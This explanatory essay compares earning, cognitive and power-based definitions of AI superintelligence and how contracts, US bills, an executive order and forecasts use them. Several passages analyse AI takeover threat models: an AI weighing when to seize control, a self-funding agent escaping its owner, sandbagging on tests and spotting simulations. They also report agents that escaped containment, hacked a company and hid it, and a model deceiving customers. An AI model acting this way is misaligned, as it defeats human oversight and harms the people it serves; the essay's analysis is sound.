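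A tester could count each copy separately, but this might be unfair to a system whose copies work as one. Competition could instead lower earnings, since rival agents might drive down the price of clerical work until none of them makes a profit.

### Intelligence without power

The same gap between ability and results appears in arguments about power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone objected that this definition would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Patel accepted the point and added that it would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

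Patel concludes that power comes mostly from the authority and trust to make many people cooperate. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, yet Britain became powerful partly because it had many people like him. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, rather than a single AI to outthink humanity.

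The Stalin example also shows how to repair the definition. Sotos notes that Stalin's brain, though not superintelligent, could kill a million people in two years because it controlled the Soviet security services, and that it could not have done so in Switzerland. To compare two minds by what they achieve, a tester has to put them in the same position. Legg and Hutter's formula does this by giving every agent the same set of environments. Like Stalin's power, a million dollars earned from a borrowed reputation is a flawed measure of intelligence because much of it comes from the earner's position.

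Critics of Patel reply that a sufficiently able mind could gain a better position. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* takes its title from the computer security term for an intruder with a minor account finding an unintended route to an administrator's powers. The post still concedes much of Patel's case, because in most situations power grows roughly in proportion to existing power. Suppose a newcomer starts with a hundredth of a rival's resources. If both grow at 5% a year, the newcomer never catches up. If greater ability raises the newcomer's growth to 30% while the rival stays at 5%, catching up takes about 22 years. A much faster rise would need a sudden jump, such as a new technology that nobody else has.

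Knowledge can also let people do things that a high position cannot. *Three Notions of "Power"* gives the example of a man who protected his family from smallpox by infecting them with cowpox, two decades before Edward Jenner popularized the method. Louis XV of France died of smallpox the same year the man did this, despite his great wealth and authority.

Several readers answered Patel. One asked whether a person with an IQ of 70 could become president, and argued that intelligence can contribute strongly to power even if charisma and ambition also matter. Others argued that a single human on the savannah is weak and a large group is strong, but that one AI can become a group by copying itself. Thousands of cooperating copies could combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's understanding of people, which rarely occur in the same person.

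The two definitions disagree less than they seem to, because Patel's argument is mainly about AI that is superintelligent in science and technology. Such a system might well lack political skill. But Bostrom's 1998 definition explicitly includes social skills, so any system that met it would be much better at winning trust than the best human negotiators and campaigners. Patel's argument is a strong reason to doubt that a brilliant mathematician would take over the world, but it is weak when applied to a system that meets the full cognitive definition.

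Legal standing and time are harder to get around. A system that cannot sign a lease or hold office needs people to do these things for it, although it might pay or persuade them. Even Truth Terminal, a much weaker agent, attracted a gift of $50,000. Sotos also argues that a brilliant plan may need physical things that don't yet exist, such as a transmitter every thousand feet around the world, and that people can resist while the system waits for those things to be built. He adds that snakes kill about 100,000 people a year despite having tiny brains.

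The history of other species doesn't settle the matter. Humans largely control what happens to chimpanzees, and many people attribute this to intelligence. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the comparison suggestive but "far from airtight", because chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice. Human control also depends on culture and technology that large groups built up over many generations. A single uneducated human might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

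### Which definition matters for danger

Carlsmith's argument for taking AI risk seriously relies on instrumental incentives, which are reasons to want something because it helps achieve something else. An agent that plans well will often benefit from gaining power, whatever its final goal. Money is one form of power, which an agent could use to rent computers for proving theorems or to buy advertising to influence an election. Autonomous earning is therefore directly relevant to whether an agent could gather resources that its owner never gave it.

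A threshold of $1 million is wrong for measuring danger. An agent that covers its own costs can keep running after its owner stops paying, provided it can rent computers elsewhere. Computing in Bottleneck Labs' three-day trial cost about $133 per agent per day, or roughly $49,000 a year. An agent that reliably earned that much could support itself while falling far short of Suleyman's target. The test's ban on illegal methods makes it even less suitable, since a dangerous agent might steal.

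The cognitive definition sets the threshold too high. Carlsmith's argument requires systems to outperform the best humans at only some set of tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering and persuasion. The systems must also make plans and understand what gaining power over people would involve. A system could do all this and still be worse than humans at other tasks, such as writing poetry. In 2021, Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070 at about 5%, and he raised it to more than 10% the following year.

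Sotos argues that a mind's danger depends mainly on what it controls, such as weapons or biotechnology, and that a malicious person using savant software is a more immediate threat than a superintelligence. A question-answering system can also be dangerous, because its answers influence what readers do. Only a system with no way to communicate or act would be harmless.

Sotos supports the argument with a formula for civilisation's median remaining lifespan, *L*, if *N* independent people or machines each have a probability *P* of ending it in any year:

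$$L = \frac{\ln 0.5}{N \ln(1-P)}$$

With 3,000 molecular biologists who each have a one-in-a-million chance *P*, the median lifespan *L* is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same chance shortens it by only 28 days. But this result depends almost entirely on giving the superintelligence the same *P* as a biologist. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance each year, equivalent to about 50,000 extra biologists. By the same formula, *L* then falls to about 13 years. Sotos replies that 50,000 people with this ability are more likely to appear first. That may be true, but it is a forecast and doesn't follow from the formula.

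### The power definition

Under the power definition, a system is superintelligent if it could overpower or disempower humanity, so a tester doesn't have to choose between these indirect signs of danger, weigh poetry against physics, or decide how many dollars show intelligence. The definition covers a system with one decisive skill and a large group of mediocre copies. It excludes a system that is brilliant but harmless, which is an advantage for someone worried about safety but a drawback for someone studying minds.

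Nobody can safely test directly whether a system could overpower humanity, because the tester would have to let it try, and success would be the disaster the test was meant to prevent. Letting it try against one town would be safer, but a town, unlike humanity, can call for outside help. A simulation of the whole world's response would depend on its designers' guesses about how people would react, and the system might realise it was in a simulation, as Fable 5.2 did in Vending-Bench 2.

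A failed attempt, or no attempt, would also show little. In Patel's interview *Joe Carlsmith*, Carlsmith lists what an AI would have to weigh before trying to take control, including what it would gain, how likely it was to succeed and how good its alternative was. Suppose the AI values control at 100, a failed attempt at 0 and continued cooperation at 60. Trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 60%. At 50%, the AI would behave exactly like one with no interest in power. If a new model or a security gap raised the chance to 70%, its behaviour could change without any earlier sign in its record.

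Testers can instead measure the parts separately, by checking whether a system can break into a practice network, persuade volunteers, support itself financially or copy itself to another computer. An earning test is useful here as one of several tests. But strong results on every test don't prove that the system could combine these abilities, and a system may deliberately do badly. A cautious tester would therefore set the warning threshold well below the level at which a takeover seems possible.

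### Whether one definition implies the other

Running a business requires forecasting, negotiating and planning, which are all cognitive tasks, so any system that meets the cognitive definition seems to have the skills to earn $1 million. To actually earn it, the system would also need access to money, customers and enough computing, and the autonomy to act on its decisions. It would also need a motive, which could be its own goal or a willingness to follow the tester's instructions. The question-answering system lacks autonomy, and the forbidden agent lacks access.

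Bostrom's cognitive definition requires superiority in "virtually all domains", so a system could meet it and still be weak at commerce. Even a system that is good at commerce might miss a short earning deadline if factories delivered late or customers paid slowly.

Assumptions about motive, access and autonomy don't help a tester infer broad superiority from earnings. Those factors determine whether an ability turns into money, but they don't show which ability it was. The tester would need to know that the system had made money in many kinds of work, that customers had preferred it to the best human experts on quality as well as price, and that luck and borrowed reputation were not responsible. Even then, the evidence would cover only abilities that people pay for, so a system could win every contract in law and engineering and still be useless at comforting a grieving friend.

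An AI could meet the power definition without meeting either of the others. One that excelled only at weapons design might be able to disempower humanity while failing most cognitive tests. It could presumably seize $1 million, but it would still fail an earning test that required it to make the money legally.

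## Writing a definition into a contract, a law or a forecast

Business partners, courts and forecasters have to choose one wording in advance and accept what it includes, whereas a tester can report both results when two definitions give different ones.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Under the 2019 agreement, OpenAI's board could cut off Microsoft's rights to later models by declaring that the company had achieved AGI. A later agreement, which the technology news site The Information described in December 2024, added a financial criterion. OpenAI would be considered to have achieved AGI once it had systems that could generate the maximum total profit owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

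Profit is easy to audit because accountants calculate it under published rules, and two of them working from the same books should get nearly the same figure. They don't have to decide whether proving theorems matters more than writing poetry. But the word "could" makes the reported clause somewhat harder to audit. If the systems only have to be capable of generating the profit, someone has to forecast their sales, and OpenAI would gain from a high forecast while Microsoft would gain from a low one.

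Even profit already earned reflects a company and its customers more than the capability of its model. Suppose a company sells $60 billion of access to its model each year, and spends $35 billion running it and $20 billion training the next one. Its profit is $5 billion a year, so it would take 20 years to earn a total of $100 billion. If it stopped training new models, it would make $25 billion a year and get there in four. If a rival then halved the market price, the company would lose $5 billion a year and never reach the total, even though its model had not changed.

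The clause also differs from the earning definition because it doesn't require autonomy, so thousands of employees could design the products, sign up the customers and collect the money. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising, and nobody took that as proof of AGI. A far more capable system might never meet the clause if a laboratory used it only for its own research and reported no profit from it.

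In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This removed the obvious conflict of interest, but their announcement gave no definition for the panel to apply. Experts could therefore disagree in good faith if one compared a model with a typical adult and another compared it with the best specialists.

The same agreement made the panel's verdict less important. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if AGI came first. Its rights to OpenAI's research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came earlier. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

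In April 2026 the companies announced another revision that cut the link between AGI and the revenue share. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030 regardless of its technical progress, up to a fixed total, and Microsoft's licence to the models still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Over seven years, the companies went from relying on a board's judgement to using a sum of money, then a panel, and finally fixed dates. A date is even easier to check than a profit, and it isn't meant to measure intelligence.

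### Three proposals to prohibit superintelligence or test for it

Lawmakers and campaigners have used the cognitive definition, the power definition or both. None of the three best-known American proposals mentions earnings.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on superintelligence, which its introduction describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a bill to stop the construction of new AI data centres, quotes the statement's call, made by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, for a prohibition "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" on safety, as well as strong public support.

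A few weeks earlier, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed a bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), that would have the Secretary of Energy set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the programme would include adversarial tests, third-party assessments and plans for extreme cases, up to nationalisation. Developers who broke the rules would pay at least $1 million a day.

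Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. They announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with a short summary on September 3, 2026. The bill they introduced on September 23 has a narrower definition than the summary.

| Proposal | Cognitive threshold | Other conditions | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, October 2025 | "Significantly outperform all humans" on nearly all cognitive tasks | None | A call for prohibition |
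| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Match or exceed humans in most domains | And long autonomous operation, and potential self-modification to get around human control | Government testing |
| Sanders–Casar summary | "Match or exceed" humans across a "broad range" of domains or tasks | Or able to disempower humanity | Ban, with up to 20 years in prison |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Exceed humans in most domains or tasks | Or able to destroy or disempower humanity | Ban, with up to 20 years in prison |

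Whether a definition joins its criteria with "and" or "or" matters as much as the thresholds. A system that answered questions better than any expert but took no action by itself would fall outside the Hawley–Blumenthal definition, which requires autonomy. It would fall under both Sanders–Casar versions, because superior cognitive performance is enough for those.

How vague a definition can be also depends on its consequences. Signing a statement commits nobody to a particular reading of "essentially all". An official who misjudges a borderline model under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill may order some unnecessary tests. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the same mistake could send an engineer to prison, and American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

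### Whether the Sanders–Casar ban would cover today's models

On an ordinary reading, the September 3 summary would almost certainly cover them. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar include any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, but they don't specify which humans they mean.

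If the comparison is with a typical adult, the leading models of late 2026 qualify. In 2025, GPT-5 got full marks for reading, writing and mathematics on the test battery by Hendrycks and colleagues, and GPT-6 Astra later learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the median human tester. These models still fail at much of the work that Epoch AI expects of its staff, but they qualify anyway, because a system can match people across one broad range of tasks while falling behind across another.

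If the comparison is with the best expert in each field, today's models probably don't qualify. They can compete with leading mathematicians, but not with the best people in a broad range of other work. Without a stated comparison group, the summary could describe either a future technology or one that companies already sell.

The sponsors used inconsistent thresholds even on the day of the announcement. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence". That wording would allow a machine exactly as capable as people, which "match or exceed" would ban.

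The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus opposed the plan within hours. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he supports a federal AI agency and accepts that a pause might be necessary, perhaps for years, but argues that a permanent ban by one country goes too far. Changing "match" to "exceed" would not address that objection.

The bill itself sets a higher threshold. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. "Most" presumably means more than half, but whether a system qualifies depends on which domains or tasks are counted. A leading model might beat typical adults on nearly all written examinations and still fail at most jobs, so a prosecutor and a defence lawyer could each use a reasonable list and reach opposite conclusions.

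The second route to a ban uses the power definition. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes it as the ability to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. No public evidence shows that a current model could do this. However, the September 3 summary had counted "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as a form of disempowerment. Undermining a government is much easier than disempowering humanity, and a large enough propaganda campaign might count as undermining one.

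### The precursor clause

Much of this uncertainty is irrelevant because the bill also bans systems that fall short of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill lists six "precursor" characteristics, defined as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, and prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them.

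The first trait is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

Today's leading models have at least one of these traits, and probably several. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. Deception is even more common. In Andon Labs' business contest, for example, Gemini 4 Neon promised customers things it did not have. Even a chatbot much too weak to hold a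 job can mislead someone, so a literal reading of the deception trait could also cover many older models.

The research trait needs more argument. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Lawyers could argue about whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating it. But the sponsors said in their September press release that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI", and automating research is enough to meet this part of the definition.

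Reason, a libertarian magazine, opposes the bill, but its conclusion that the ban would cover existing AI is convincing because it rests on the bill's wording and the sponsors' own description. The precursor clause also makes the definition of superintelligence nearly redundant. Nearly any system better than people in most domains could accelerate AI research, so the clause would already ban it. Prosecutors could prove that one trait without having to settle the hard question of whether the system was superintelligent.

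A cautious legislator may want that. A ban that applies only to finished superintelligence would come too late if the system could resist being shut down, so the law needs an earlier trigger. But a trigger early enough to be safe also catches products with ordinary uses. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. Read literally, the precursor clause leaves less room for such breakthroughs than he suggested, because a model that could speed up drug research might well speed up AI research too. The criminal penalties also apply to reckless violations, so a developer who ignored an obvious risk that a model had one of the traits could be guilty without intending to build such a model.

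The bill's temporary pause has a much clearer boundary. It would apply to systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, according to Stan. A common estimate for training a standard language model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. A model with 300 billion values, trained on 6 trillion tokens, would need about 1.08 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and fall just above the line. Inspectors could check this from a developer's records before anyone used the model.

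Like the $100 billion figure, the computing threshold is easier to check than the ability it is meant to indicate. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability, developers can match a model that was just above the threshold with one that falls below it. Lawmakers would need to lower the threshold regularly to keep covering equally capable systems.

Casar has since suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. The new bill would need to define that term, because the September bill uses it once without defining it. For example, if a model writes 90% of the code for its successor while engineers choose every experiment, the law would have to specify whether that is self-improvement or ordinary software development with a powerful tool.

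### Calling all AI "Super Intelligence"

Six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Donald Trump signed an order that uses nearly the same word to mean something else. Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". Roll Call reports that Trump had explained his preference at the United Nations a week earlier, saying that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake".

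The executive order renames AI "super intelligence" (SI) without raising the threshold for what qualifies. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that SI includes the existing legal definition of AI, from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. That definition covers any machine-based system that can, for human-defined objectives, make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments.

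In federal documents, "Super Intelligence" covers even a spam filter, which qualifies because it predicts which messages are unwanted. It also covers film recommenders, chess engines and conventional trading bots, though all of these programs are worse than a child at almost everything. The definition's reference to human-defined objectives might exclude a far more capable machine if that machine could pursue only its own goals.

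Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, so no company gained or lost a legal duty when Trump signed the order. But Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that organisations now have a terminology problem in their AI governance programmes. A supplier might find "SI" in a federal tender but "AI" in the statute behind it and in the state law and international standard that its product must also meet, though all four may refer to the same technology, such as a spam filter. Someone who searches federal reports for warnings about superintelligence can no longer tell from the word alone whether the subject is a machine smarter than people.

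The order also asks for a new statutory definition. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft one, which set the deadline at November 28. No draft is publicly known as of early December, though Kratsios may have submitted one without publishing it.

The draft could keep the old scope under the new name or reserve the name for more advanced systems. Wiley expects that the change could affect related laws such as the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds research. If Congress narrowed the definition in those laws, programmes written for ordinary AI might lose their legal basis. If it kept the broad definition and also passed the Sanders–Casar bill, federal law would promote "super intelligence", which would include ordinary AI, and ban "artificial superintelligence", which would refer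 to more dangerous systems.

### Forecasts with different finishing lines

Two forecasts from 2026 seem to differ by about twenty years. Shane Legg provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute reported median dates of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

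The forecasts concern different milestones. Legg uses "minimal AGI" for an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive task people can typically do. The institute asked about AI that beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that could write adequate contracts, lesson plans and accounts might meet Legg's definition while doing worse than good lawyers, teachers and accountants.

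The word "every" makes the institute's date later still, because the milestone isn't reached until AI meets the standard for the last occupation. If AI met it for 99 occupations in 2030 and for the hundredth in 2048, the milestone would arrive in 2048. Someone who expected enormous changes by 2030 could therefore forecast the same date as someone who expected little to happen before the 2040s.

The institute's dates are also conditional on the milestone arriving this century. Suppose a forecaster gives it an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The overall chance of it arriving by 2050 is then 40%. Legg's estimate has no such condition, so the two are not directly comparable.

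Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Each was asked, at random, either when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people or when they could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so the second date should not be much later. The dates are now out of date, but because the questions were assigned at random, differences between the respondents cannot easily explain the 69-year gap.

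The institute put the question to its two groups in the same words, which isolates the effect of who was asked. Their medians were only three years apart, so being an expert or a superforecaster evidently made little difference to the answer. But each median summarizes a whole group, whereas Legg is a single forecaster who co-founded DeepMind. An insider sees unreleased results, and also works among people who have staked their careers on rapid progress.

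The date of the question also matters. The institute polled its panel in April and May, before the fluid-flow proof and several other mathematical results, while Legg gave the 65% estimate in November. Part of the twenty-year gap comes from the definition, but some may come from differences between the forecasters and some from six months of news. The published figures don't show how much each contributes. Asking Legg and the panel both questions in the same week would separate the effect of the definition from that of the forecasters and remove the effect of the news.

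Neither milestone is superintelligence under the cognitive definition. Beating nine out of ten professionals is well short of being far better than the best, so someone who accepted the institute's dates would presumably expect superintelligence to come later.

### Three systems under each definition

The table applies the definitions to three systems. The trading program has turned $100,000 into $1 million in a few months without help and can do nothing else. The leading model represents systems such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The hypothetical mind is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task, but could have any goals and permissions.

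| Definition | Trading program | Leading 2026 model | Hypothetical all-round mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning definition, at $1 million | Meets it | Not shown; online businesses lost money | Only with access, autonomy and a reason to earn |
| Cognitive definition | Fails | Fails | Meets it |
| Power definition | Fails | No evidence that it qualifies | Probably, if it can act or influence people |
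| OpenAI's charter, for AGI | Fails | Not shown | Probably, if it is autonomous |
| Reported $100 billion clause, for AGI | Fails | Depends on a sales forecast | Depends on its owner and customers |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Fails | Fails | Meets it |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Fails | Arguable | Only if it is autonomous and could modify itself to escape control |
| Sanders–Casar summary | Fails | Meets it, compared with typical adults | Meets it |
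| Sanders–Casar bill, main definition | Fails | Depends on the list of tasks and the humans | Meets it |
| Sanders–Casar bill, precursor clause | Probably fails | Almost certainly meets it | Meets it |
| Executive Order 14434 | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it, unless it can pursue only its own goals |
| Legg's "Minimal AGI" | Fails | Not yet, judging by Legg's forecast | Meets it |
| Forecasting Research Institute's milestone | Fails | Fails | Meets it |
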